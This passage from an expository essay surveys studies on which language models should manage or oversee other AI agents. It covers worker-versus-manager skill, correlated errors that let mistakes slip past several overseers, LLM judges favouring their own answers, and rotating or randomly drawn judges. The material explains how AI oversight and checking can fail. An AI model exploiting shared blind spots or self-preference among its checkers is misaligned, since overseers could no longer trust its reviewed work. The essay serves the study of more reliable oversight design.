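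The correlation would be weak evidence even about workers. Nine of the 24 possible orders of four models produce a rank correlation of −0.4 or lower. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were one question apart working alone, and DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5-mini were one question apart in the managed system. If both pairs had finished in the opposite order, the correlation would have been +0.4. A fifth model from the same paper, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 47.88% alone and 60.61% under Gemini. Including it changes the correlation from −0.4 to +0.1.

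### The same workers under different managers

Ruan and colleagues also compared two managers, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, with Gemini as the worker in both cases. The system answered 80.0% of the questions under Gemini and 57.0% under Qwen3-8B. Gemini alone answered 49.1%, so even the small manager seems to have helped a stronger worker.

Qwen3-8B is also a far weaker worker. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave it tools, and it answered 15.2% of GAIA questions alone, or 21.8% when it wrote out its reasoning first. The two studies used different tools, but the gap between the models is too large for that to matter much. The better worker was therefore the better manager, but a comparison of two such unequal models is a poor guide to choosing among strong candidates.

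In *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared two models closer in ability, using a cooking game. Agents fetch ingredients, cook them and deliver dishes before the orders expire. When each model controlled a single cook, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 26 orders and GPT-4o completed 20. Each then wrote plans for teams of one to six workers. The workers ran one of three weaker models and chose their own actions.

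Workers completed more orders under Claude's plans in 15 of the 18 comparisons between the planners and fewer in two, with one tie. With six workers running Llama 3.1 70B, the team completed 77 orders under Claude and 42 under GPT-4o, a much larger gap than when the two models played alone. These figures have no margins of error, but a pattern this consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

*How to Train a Leader* comes closest to the ideal experiment because it tested Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B both alone and as leaders of the same team. The team contained one copy of each model. Its members answered a question separately, the leader read their answers and wrote its own, and the members then revised theirs, for five rounds in all. The table covers leaders with no special training on three benchmarks: MMLU (factual knowledge), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) and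 MATH (competition mathematics). Figures are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Gap between best and worst model alone | Gap between best and worst leader | Gain from promoting the best worker instead of a random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 9.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| MATH | 19.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

On every benchmark, the three models ranked in the same order as leaders as they did working alone, so merit promotion would have picked the best leader each time. But the gaps between the models were smaller when they led, and the gains of about one point on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard are small enough to be chance. In the earlier formula, the advantage of merit promotion depends on both the transfer correlation, which was high here, and the spread in overseer skill, which was small.

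The gaps probably shrank because every leader could read Qwen's answers. Alone, Gemma solved 46.8% of the MATH problems and Qwen solved 66.6%, but as a leader Gemma could adopt a correct solution from Qwen, and it reached 65.5%. The leaders also had an easier job than most managers, since they merged complete answers and never divided up a task.

These comparisons give little support to the Peter hypothesis about managers. Models that were clearly better at the work were usually better at managing it too, so a designer who has only worker scores should prefer the stronger worker to a model picked at random. But the comparisons cover few candidate models, most of them from 2024 or 2025, and the large differences in management are between models that also differ greatly as workers.

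### Skills that a worker score doesn't measure

Part of a manager's job is deciding what to tell the workers. Ruan and colleagues tested this on 50 GAIA questions. The system answered 86% correctly when workers received only an instruction, 84% when they received everything the manager knew, and 96% when the manager selected the relevant background for each worker. The first two results are probably no different from each other, but both are lower than the third, which suggests that a good selection helps.

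Managers also have to choose workers, and Gemini was not very good at this. When it could pick from several models for each subtask, the system answered 72.1% of the 165 questions correctly, compared with 80.0% when every worker ran Gemini. Letting it choose saved only nine cents per question. Ruan and colleagues then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the manager's instructions over five rounds, which raised accuracy to 75.2% and cut the average cost from $0.70 to $0.57. A manager's performance therefore depends on its instructions as well as on the model.

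Amayuelas and colleagues found a similar weakness in the cooking game. As a planner, Claude struggled to work out different workers' abilities during the game, and it used the workers more efficiently when its instructions included how often each worker model's actions had succeeded. A model that solves problems alone never has to judge other workers' abilities, so two models with equal worker scores could differ greatly in how well they do it.

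Amayuelas and colleagues also gave six models a simpler test of matching agents to tasks at the lowest total cost. Larger models generally found the best match more often. The test resembles the Assignment Game that predicted success among human managers, but Amayuelas and colleagues did not check whether it predicts success in the kitchen task.

### How much of the work the manager does

Żywot and colleagues varied the manager and the workers separately, using models from the Qwen3 family. The manager had three workers: one searched the web, one ran code and one read files. The manager had 8 or 32 billion parameters, and the workers had 1.7, 8 or 32 billion. The researchers could also turn on explicit reasoning, which makes a model write out intermediate steps before it answers.

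| Worker size | GAIA score, 8B manager without reasoning | GAIA score, 8B manager with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 7.9 | 23.0 |
| 8B | 12.7 | 23.0 |
| 32B | 13.3 | 23.6 |

When the manager reasoned explicitly, the size of the workers made little difference. Enabling reasoning only in the 8B workers raised the score just slightly, from 12.7 to 15.8. Żywot and colleagues conclude that planning quality limits such systems more than worker quality does.

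Alternatively, a reasoning manager may do much of the work itself. With reasoning switched on, the average number of tool calls per question fell from 2.7 to 1.1, so the manager typically called on its workers about once. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, reasoning also raised the 8B model's score from 20% to 40% when it worked alone with tools, and from 20% to 55% when it worked as a manager. In a system like this, managing well largely means solving problems well, so worker scores should predict manager performance fairly well.

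However, a larger model was not reliably a better manager. Working alone with tools and reasoning, the 32B model scored 23.0 on GAIA and the 8B model 21.8. Żywot and colleagues report moderate gains from using the 32B model as a manager with reasoning. But with 8B workers and reasoning at both levels, the system scored 21.2 under the 32B manager and 24.8 under the 8B manager. The difference is only six questions out of 165, so it could be chance, but promoting the better worker here would have meant choosing the lower-scoring manager.

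Workers matter much more when the manager can only delegate. In Ruan and colleagues' system, replacing Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the worker lowered the score from 80.0% to 60.6%. Replacing Gemini with Qwen3-8B as the manager lowered it to 57.0%, only slightly worse. In the cooking game, with Claude as the manager, a team of six completed 77 orders when the workers ran Llama 3.1 70B and 30 when they ran GPT-4o-mini.

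A designer who can't afford to use the best model everywhere should therefore usually make it the manager if the manager does most of the reasoning, but not necessarily if the manager only delegates. In the cooking game, Claude completed 98 orders for $27.10 when it controlled all six cooks directly, and 77 orders for $15.90 when it planned for six Llama workers. The second setup completed about a third more orders per dollar.

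### Training a model to manage

In the simulations of human careers, training people after promotion worked best. Experiments with language models can separate training for the manager's job from training for the worker's job.

*How to Train a Leader* trained two versions of Qwen2.5 by having them attempt problems many times and rewarding correct answers. One version was given only the problem, while the other was also given the answers of the three team members, as a leader would be.

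| Qwen2.5 as leader after | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 73.1% | 76.4% | 69.7% |
| Training to work alone | 74.2% | 78.3% | 72.9% |
| Training to lead | 75.9% | 86.5% | 75.0% |

On two of the three benchmarks, training the model to work alone improved it more as a worker than as a leader. On BIG-Bench Hard, this training raised its score when working alone by 5.8 points, from 73.3% to 79.1%, but raised its score as a leader by only 1.9 points. Training it to lead raised its score as a leader by 10.1 points.

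This is close to Lazear's case of ability useful only in the old job. A designer who compares a model trained heavily on a worker benchmark with one without that training could therefore promote the wrong one.

After training to lead a team and an additional round of fine-tuning, Qwen correctly answered 85.5% of BIG-Bench Hard questions on its own, more than the version trained to work alone. Estornell, Ton, Taufiq and Li suggest that seeing other models' solutions exposed it to a wider range of approaches. A worker score would therefore have correctly picked out this leader, even though it doesn't measure how well a model leads.

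Training can also change which candidate is best. Before training, Gemma did slightly better than Qwen on MMLU, both alone and as a leader. After both were trained to lead, Qwen scored 75.9% and Gemma 75.0%. The gap is small, but a designer who plans to train the manager should compare the candidates again afterwards.

Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 2,000 records of Gemini managing other tasks. When it managed Gemini workers, its GAIA score rose from 57.0% before training to 68.5% after, which closed half the gap to Gemini as manager. The trained model also made 56% more attempts, and the average cost per question rose from $0.36 to $0.68. Some of the improvement may therefore come from trying more often, although knowing when to try again is part of managing.

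### The power to send work back

A manager with authority over its workers can also make their output worse. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* tests this with business reports on 43 gaming laptops, which agents wrote from product listings and customer reviews. Two teams wrote a report on each laptop, using the same tools and data. Each team had a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager. One team's manager could send work back for revision up to twice, while the other's could only comment. Five models then scored the reports from 1 to 5.

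Authority did not improve quality on any measure. Teams without it averaged 4.72 for usefulness, and teams with it averaged 4.62 (p = 0.009). Teams without authority also scored higher for clear writing, though this result depends partly on which models do the judging. Teams with authority processed 51.5% more text.

The harm seems to come from the revisions. Before revision, drafts from teams with authority were as long as the other teams' reports and contained no more hedging. When a manager demanded changes, the writer typically kept about 88% of the draft and added qualifications, and the final reports contained 53% more words such as "may" and "could". In the 11 cases where the manager sent nothing back, the team with authority scored slightly higher than its counterpart, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

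There is only weak evidence that readers would notice the difference. Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops. Excluding one tie, they preferred the report from the team without authority in 21 of 39 choices, and they often disagreed with each other.

The paper proposes that a manager's authority helps when the manager can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. The experiment could not test the first claim. Only the laptops' specifications could be checked against a known answer, and 85 of the 86 reports listed them all correctly, so the managers had almost nothing to fix there.

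The experiment chose its managers at random from four models, but the main analysis doesn't compare them. The results suggest that a good manager has to know when to leave a draft alone. A manager as strict as GPT-5.5 was with correct proofs might demand many unnecessary revisions, although nobody appears to have tested this.

### Teams without a manager

A designer could also do without a manager. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using the same computing budget for each. Teams with a central manager did 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. But on a planning task where each step depended on earlier ones, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse. Teams also tended to do worse when the single agent could already solve more than about 45% of the tasks.

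By that rule, Gemini should have gained nothing from a manager on GAIA, since it answered 49% of the questions alone. But its score rose to 80% in Ruan and colleagues' system. The benchmarks differ, and so do the budgets. The managed system cost $0.79 per question, compared with $0.07 for Gemini alone, so part of the gain may come from the extra computing rather than good management. The comparison between Gemini and Qwen3-8B as managers has the same problem, because the system cost less than half as much under Qwen3-8B.

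Dochkina (2026) argues in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* that capable agents do better when they organise themselves. In one arrangement, a coordinator assigned roles to the other agents, which then worked at the same time. In another, the agents took turns in a fixed order, read all the earlier agents' finished work and chose their own roles. With 16 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, average quality was 0.875 when they took turns and 0.767 under a coordinator, on a scale from 0.25 to 1. Teams running DeepSeek V3.2 or GLM-5 did about 12% better when they took turns.

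This doesn't show that the coordinator was the problem, because the agents that took turns could read one another's finished work, while the coordinator's workers could not. In a smaller pilot with GPT-4.1 mini, Dochkina also tested agents that chose their roles all at once, with only a record of roles from earlier tasks. Their average quality was 0.503, compared with 0.640 under a coordinator and 0.724 for agents that took turns, so a coordinator was much better than no coordination within the task.

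In a separate test with eight agents, letting agents choose their own roles improved Claude Sonnet 4.6's results by 3.5% compared with fixed roles, but worsened GLM-5's by 9.6%. All these scores come from a judge model on artificial tasks. Because each coordinator ran the same model as its workers, the experiment can't show whether a better coordinator would have closed the gap. If the result holds on real work, a designer with strong models could avoid choosing a manager, but the agents would have to work one at a time.

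## When the overseer makes the same mistakes as the worker

Peter and Hull's overseers fail because they are bad at the job. An AI overseer can be good at the job in general and still miss one worker's errors because it would have made the same ones. Merit promotion makes this more likely, since a designer can put copies of the best model in every position. In the online shop, a model might write refund code that pays twice because it wrongly assumes the payment system ignores repeated requests. If the same model checks the code, it may miss the error because it makes the same assumption.

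The transfer correlation doesn't capture this problem because it uses a single number for each model's skill as an overseer, regardless of which model the overseer is checking.

### Measuring how alike two models are

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore remove the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

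similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on another 1.3%, for a chance agreement of 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is 0.42. For two models that are right only half the time, the same 80% agreement gives a similarity of 0.70. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two models that narrowly prefer different options count as partly agreeing.

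Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 hard questions. The judges, which did not see the correct answers, accepted more answers from models similar to themselves. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

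The correlation between similarity and acceptance was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for every judge after adjustment for the judged models' accuracy. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is an imperfect guide to the quality of free-text answers, so the adjustment may have missed some real differences in quality. Goel and colleagues also note that they have not shown that similarity causes the leniency.

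Models also seem to become more alike as they improve. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found greater similarity in the more accurate groups. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure. When two of 71 models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate pairs agreed on wrong answers more often, even after accounting for whether they came from the same company. A designer who picks both the worker and the overseer from the top of a leaderboard is therefore likely to get two models with similar weaknesses.

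### Two overseers who each miss 20% of errors

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two overseers both accept the same false claim, which they call false agreement. If the overseers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then

share missed by both = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

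The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from shared weaknesses. If each overseer misses 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get past both. If their misses correlate at 0.25, 4% + 0.25 × 16% = 8% get past both. The second overseer then catches 60% of the errors that get past the first, instead of 80%.

A correlation of 0.25 between models' errors is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open models, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters, whether claims from five datasets were true. After an adjustment for the models' tendency to answer yes, their errors correlated at 0.25 on average, and both models in an average pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. If their errors had been independent, both would have accepted 9.3%, so correlation added 4.0 points. Reading the models' internal activations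 instead of their answers lowered the shared rate to 9.1%, but only because those readings were more accurate, since their errors were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

The formula applies to two overseers. With three, the correlations between pairs don't determine the share of errors that all three miss, which in this example could be anywhere from 0% to 8%. The last row of the table therefore uses an assumption from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026). Each error has a hidden difficulty that is the same for every overseer, and a random amount is added separately for each overseer. An overseer misses the error if the total is too high. Both the difficulty and the random amounts are normally distributed, and every pair's misses correlate at 0.25.

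| Number of overseers | Errors all of them miss, if independent | Errors all of them miss, if misses correlate at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 4.2% |

When misses are correlated, the third overseer catches just under half of the errors that reach it. Even this estimate may be too high. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics and programming problems, all of them failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the correlations between pairs implied.

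Error rates also set limits on the overlap between two overseers:

max(0, p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ share missed by both ≤ the smaller of p₁ and p₂

If two overseers each miss 20% of false claims, the share they both miss can be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Calculating these limits requires the overseers' error rates, which a designer has to measure on claims with known answers. Gorbett and colleagues propose a lower limit that needs no answers. They give each overseer pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both overseers accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is true. Suppose they both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. This shows a false agreement rate of at least 6%. The test can't detect the other four shared errors, because in those pairs at least one overseer accepted only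 the false claim and so didn't contradict itself.

On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what a typical pair of models jointly accepted was false, but this test could prove only 2 to 11%. Agreement between two overseers is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The models in this experiment judged ready-made claims, and Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors overlap more when one model checks another's work.

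### Judges that prefer their own answers

The overlap in mistakes should be greatest when the worker and the overseer are the same model. Chen and colleagues found that strong solvers are generally good judges. They also counted how often their 11 judges preferred their own answers. Some of this preference is justified, because a strong model's answer is often the better one. On mathematics problems that only one of the two models being compared had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer.

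The preference is harmful when the judge's own answer is wrong and the other is right. In those cases, Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on factual questions. Stronger judges were more likely to make this mistake on the questions they had got wrong. Their preference for their own answers can still be right most of the time, because strong models are seldom wrong. If Qwen's answer is the right one in 96 of 100 comparisons, it can choose its own answer almost every time and be right in about 97% of those choices. But a model that checks its own work has to catch its few wrong answers, which have little effect on that average.

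Much of the harmful preference may not depend on who wrote the answer. A judge that can't solve a question may be unable to recognise a wrong answer from anyone. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) by replacing the judge's wrong answer with one from another model. On average, this control explained about 90% of the harmful preference measured in earlier experiments.

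The remainder was largest in some of the bigger models. On factual questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% chance of being the better answer, about 19 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. This estimate, based on only 50 questions, suggests that using a different model as the worker would help this judge, but it would still choose a wrong answer about 43% of the time on questions it can't solve.

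Hiding the author's identity can also help. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge selections instead of written text, so that writing style could not affect the scores. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made a selection. Judges scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another's, whether or not the label was true. A designer can easily remove such labels, but this won't help a checker that shares the worker's misunderstanding.

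Chen and colleagues found that judges' harmful preference was lower when they reasoned before giving a verdict. Using the stricter control, Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning helped only inconsistently and seemed to worsen the bias in Qwen models.

### A better overseer or a more different one

Lu and colleagues measured what a designer gains by using a checker from another family of models. They defined the gain as the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the worker's own accuracy. If a worker is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the checker accepts are right, the gain is 15 points. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from models in their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. The newer Qwen3 and DeepSeek models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers, because they had already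 rechecked their work while solving the problems, in 96% and 73% of their outputs respectively.

Some of the advantage of checking across families probably comes from differences in the workers' strength. A strong model checking its own answers has to find a strong worker's errors, which are hard to catch, while the other families in the experiment included many weaker workers. But Lu and colleagues also found that, among pairs from different families, the gain was smaller when the two models' solutions were more similar.

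Gorbett and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from mixing families. With one method of reading the models' activations, the correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement was slightly higher across families.

The earlier formula can be used to compare accuracy with difference. Suppose the first overseer misses 20% of errors and the designer is choosing a second.

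| Second overseer | Errors it misses | Correlation with the first | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |

Switching families helps about as much here as lowering the second overseer's miss rate by five points. If two candidates are equally good, the designer should choose the one from the other family, but a clearly better candidate from the same family is preferable to a weak one from the other.

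Experiments on combining several models' answers support the same conclusion. Turkmen and colleagues prove that choosing the most accurate models is best when their errors are independent, but not necessarily when they are correlated. On medical questions, combining the five most accurate models gave an error rate of 17.0%. Selecting for both accuracy and low overlap produced a group of five strong models from four developers and lowered the error rate to 16.3%. Selecting mainly for models that gave different answers added weak ones, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and the error rate stopped improving at about 17.3%.

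Whether two models belong to the same family is only a rough guide to how much their errors overlap. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiment, false agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, so a designer would learn more by testing the intended pair on work like the work it will do.

### What a random draw can change

A lottery can help when merit promotion would make the same model both worker and checker. Suppose model A, the best of five, does all the work. If merit promotion also makes A the checker, A will miss 40% of its own errors. Each of the other four models would miss 25% of them, so choosing the checker by lottery from all five lowers the average share missed to 28%, and excluding A from the lottery lowers it to 25%.

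These figures are invented, but they limit the earlier conclusion that any positive transfer correlation justifies merit promotion for a model that can be copied freely. That conclusion holds when overseers check other models' work. When A would be checking itself, a lottery does better if the other candidates miss fewer of A's errors on average than A does, even if A is the best checker of everyone else's work. Most of the benefit comes from not choosing A, though, and a designer can exclude A without a lottery.

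Drawing a new overseer for each case can also expose a recurring mistake. Suppose the same error appears ten times and three of the five candidates would always miss it. If the designer draws one overseer and keeps it, the error has a 60% chance of getting through all ten times. With a new draw each time, the chance is 0.6%. The expected number of misses is six either way, but one catch may be enough for someone to fix the cause.

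A random draw can't catch an error that every model in the pool would miss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how 1,000 pairs of sentences were related, using the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. Some of those 51 may be matters of opinion, but no lottery among these judges would have produced the accepted answer. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about as much as two independent ones:

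effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

Keeping only the best judge from each family did not help, and the effective number fell to 1.9.

In other pools, some model nearly always has the right answer, but choosing an overseer at random doesn't identify which one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of legal questions. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

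In a simulated job market, Kim, Garg and colleagues had each of 20 firms use a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job, then interview the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked people at random. Many of those applicants may have been unsuitable. But if the models wrongly rejected someone for a shared reason, using a variety of models would have done little to help that person.

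## Fixed, random and rotating judges compared

The case for drawing overseers at random has so far rested mainly on simulations and arithmetic. The closest test with language models is *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), in which five models judged one another's answers: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The models took two benchmarks. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions on general subjects, and judges mark the answers from 1 to 10. MindEval simulates 50 sessions of mental health support, with marks from 1 to 5. Each model answered every MT-Bench question ten times and went through every MindEval session five times. All five models then marked every answer, including their own. With this complete set of marks, the researchers could draw smaller samples and see what would have happened under four ways of assigning judges:

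- One judge, drawn at random, marks everything.
- A new judge is drawn at random for each answer.
- All five judges mark each answer.
- The judges take turns, so that each marks an equal share. This is rotation, which Zhu and colleagues call CyclicJudge.

### Why a model's score varies

Zhu and colleagues treat each mark as a sum of five parts:

mark = panel average + scenario effect + generation effect + judge offset + residual

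The panel average is the mark the model would get from all five judges in the long run. The scenario effect is how much easier or harder one question is for that model than another. The generation effect arises because the model answers the same question differently each time. The judge offset is how far a judge's marks for that model average above or below the panel's. The residual is everything else, such as a judge being lenient on one question and strict on the next.

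Let n be the number of questions, B the number of marks per question and K the number of judges. The variances of the generation effect, judge offset and residual are σ_g², σ_j² and σ_r². The scenario effect adds the same amount whoever judges, so the formulas leave it out. The variance of a model's benchmark score is then

all judges mark each answer: (Kσ_g² + σ_r²) / (nB)

a random judge for each answer: (σ_g² + σ_j² + σ_r²) / (nB)

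rotation: (σ_g² + σ_r²) / (nB)

When all five judges mark each answer, their offsets cancel, but the same number of marks covers only a fifth as many answers, so generation variance contributes five times as much. Drawing one judge at random for each answer covers more answers, but some judges get more turns than others by chance, which adds judge variance. Rotation covers as many answers as the random draw, and the offsets still cancel because each judge gets the same number of turns. Its variance is therefore never higher than that of the other two methods.

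For one judge who marks everything, the same model gives

σ_j² + (σ_g² + σ_r²) / (nB)

Here nothing divides the judge variance, so more questions and more answers can't reduce it.

On MT-Bench, for example, Llama received an average mark of 8.71 from itself, 8.58 from Gemini, 7.87 from Qwen, 7.26 from Claude and 6.90 from GPT-5.2. The judge variance was 0.503, the generation variance 0.238 and the residual variance 1.130. With five marks on each of 80 questions, nB is 400.

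| Who judges Llama's answers | Variance of Llama's score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One random judge throughout | 0.5064 | 0.71 |
| All five judges on each answer | 0.0058 | 0.08 |
| A new random judge for each answer | 0.0047 | 0.07 |
| Rotation | 0.0034 | 0.06 |

Replacing one permanent judge with a randomly drawn judge for each answer removes about 99% of the variance. Rotating judges on a schedule instead removes 27% of the remaining variance, so most of the benefit comes from changing judges at all.

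### How often each method found the winner

A judge who is equally strict with every model changes their scores without changing their ranking, so Zhu and colleagues also tested whether each method ranked the models correctly. They treated the ranking based on every mark from all five judges as correct, and drew 5,000 samples with five marks per question.

| Who judges | Wrong model came top | Average rank correlation with the panel |
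|---|---|---|
| One random judge throughout | 51.3% | 0.716 |
| A new random judge for each answer | 32.8% | 0.955 |
| All five judges on each answer | 27.2% | 0.969 |
| Rotation | 20.0% | 0.980 |

Marking more answers made every method more accurate except the permanent judge. At 50 marks per question, the wrong model ranked first in 6.7% of samples with random draws, 2.5% with all five judges and 0.2% with rotation. The permanent judge was still wrong about half the time, because some judges rate a different model highest. Llama ranked Claude first, and GPT-5.2 ranked itself first.

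On MindEval, four of the five judges ranked the models in the same order as the panel. The permanent judge put the wrong model first in about 20% of samples, which is the chance of drawing the fifth judge, Qwen. The other three methods never put the wrong model first.

Across all the marks on MT-Bench, Gemini averaged 8.75 and GPT-5.2 averaged 8.72, so a method could name the wrong winner and still pick a model that was almost as good. The error rates therefore overstate how serious the mistakes were. Rank correlations are a better way to compare the methods, and by that measure random draws did nearly as well as rotation.

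### The judge nobody compared with the lottery

The permanent judge in this experiment was also drawn at random. The results therefore compare drawing one judge for the whole benchmark with drawing a new judge for each answer, and don't show how either method compares with choosing the best judge.

In the published marks, Gemini, as sole judge of all the MT-Bench answers, ranked the five models in the same order as the panel. It also gave itself a lead of 0.17 over GPT-5.2, five times the panel's margin. A rough calculation from the variances suggests that a permanent Gemini judge with five marks per question would have named the wrong winner less than 1% of the time, compared with 20% for rotation.

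Under merit promotion, Gemini would have become the judge because it was the best worker on MT-Bench. Claude was the best worker on MindEval and also reproduced the panel's order there. Across the five models, the rank correlation between MT-Bench score and agreement with the panel as a judge was about 0.97.

This is weak evidence for merit promotion, because the same panel supplied both the worker scores and the standard for judging. Each judge makes up a fifth of the panel, and the judges with the widest range of marks have the most influence on its order. Gemini's average marks for the five models ranged from 7.16 to 9.88, while Qwen's ranged only from 7.87 to 8.02. By always putting itself first, Gemini would also have picked the right winner whenever it won. Leaving out the marks Gemini gave would turn its lead over GPT-5.2 into a tie. But the other three judges marked Gemini about 0.16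 higher than GPT-5.2 on average, so Gemini would still lead if both models' marks were left out.

The panel's margin was only 0.03 largely because GPT-5.2 marked its own answers 0.47 higher than Gemini's. Rotation preserves this kind of bias, since each model still marks a fifth of its own work. A designer could remove it by excluding each model from the pool of judges for its own answers.

Rotation also preserves any bias that all the judges share, such as the overlapping errors described in the previous section. If every judge gives a long answer one extra point, the panel average for that answer is also one point too high. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the panel average is not the truth and that the panel needs checking against human experts. They also assume that every judge costs the same. If one judge costs ten times as much as another, giving them equal shares of the judging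 may be a poor use of the budget.

Rotation does have the advantage that nobody has to measure the judges' offsets first. Such measurements don't carry over well from one job to another. For example, Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

### Verdicts that nobody averages

Rotation works in this experiment because a lenient mark on one question offsets a strict mark on another. A checker in a chain of agents more often accepts or rejects a single piece of work, and rejecting a correct piece doesn't make up for accepting a faulty one.

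Suppose five checkers miss 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% of errors, and the workers make 100 errors. If each miss is otherwise independent, the results are as follows.

| Who checks | Expected number of errors missed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| One random checker throughout | 20 | 8.1 |
| A new random checker for each error | 20 | 4.0 |
| Rotation | 20 | 3.9 |
| The best checker throughout | 10 | 3.0 |

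Rotating checkers makes the number of misses more predictable without lowering its expected value. Like random promotion in the simulations, it is a hedge for a designer who can't tell the candidates apart. It is hardly better than fresh random draws here, because most of the remaining variation comes from individual verdicts.

Averaging doesn't always favour rotation either. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, studied judges that differ in cost and in how much their marks vary, but are all right on average. They proved that a designer can then do no better than to give each answer to a single judge, the one with the lowest

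cost per mark × variance of its marks

Suppose one judge costs 1 cent per mark and its marks have a variance of 1, while another costs 5 cents per mark and its marks have a variance of 0.3. Cost times variance is 1 for the first judge and 1.5 for the second. For 30 cents, the cheaper judge gives 30 marks, whose average has a variance of 0.033. The other gives six marks, whose average has a variance of 0.05. Spending all the money on the cheaper judge would be better than dividing it between the two.

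The difference from rotation comes from the assumption about bias. When judges have different offsets, a designer needs several judges to cancel them out, but when judges differ only in noise, sharing the work wastes money on the noisier ones. In Lee and colleagues' experiment with real ratings, the error levelled off above zero however large the budget. They suggest that the judges' averages may have differed from the reference scores, in which case the judges were biased after all.

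### Rules that learn from results

A designer who doesn't know which judge is best can find out while the system is running. Statisticians call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown payouts, and each pull used to learn about a poor machine could have gone to the best one.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 cases and two checkers, one right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Choosing between them by lottery gives 750 correct verdicts on average, and always using the better one gives 800. A designer who tries each on 100 cases and keeps the one that did better would pick the right checker about 95% of the time and get about 786 correct verdicts on average. This only works if the designer can find out whether the trial verdicts were right.

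Many bandit algorithms never stop experimenting, in case the options change. One of them, EXP3, gives each option a weight and draws among the options at random. With a fifth of the probability reserved for exploration, the rule is

chance of an option = 0.8 × (its weight / total weight) + 0.2 / (number of options)

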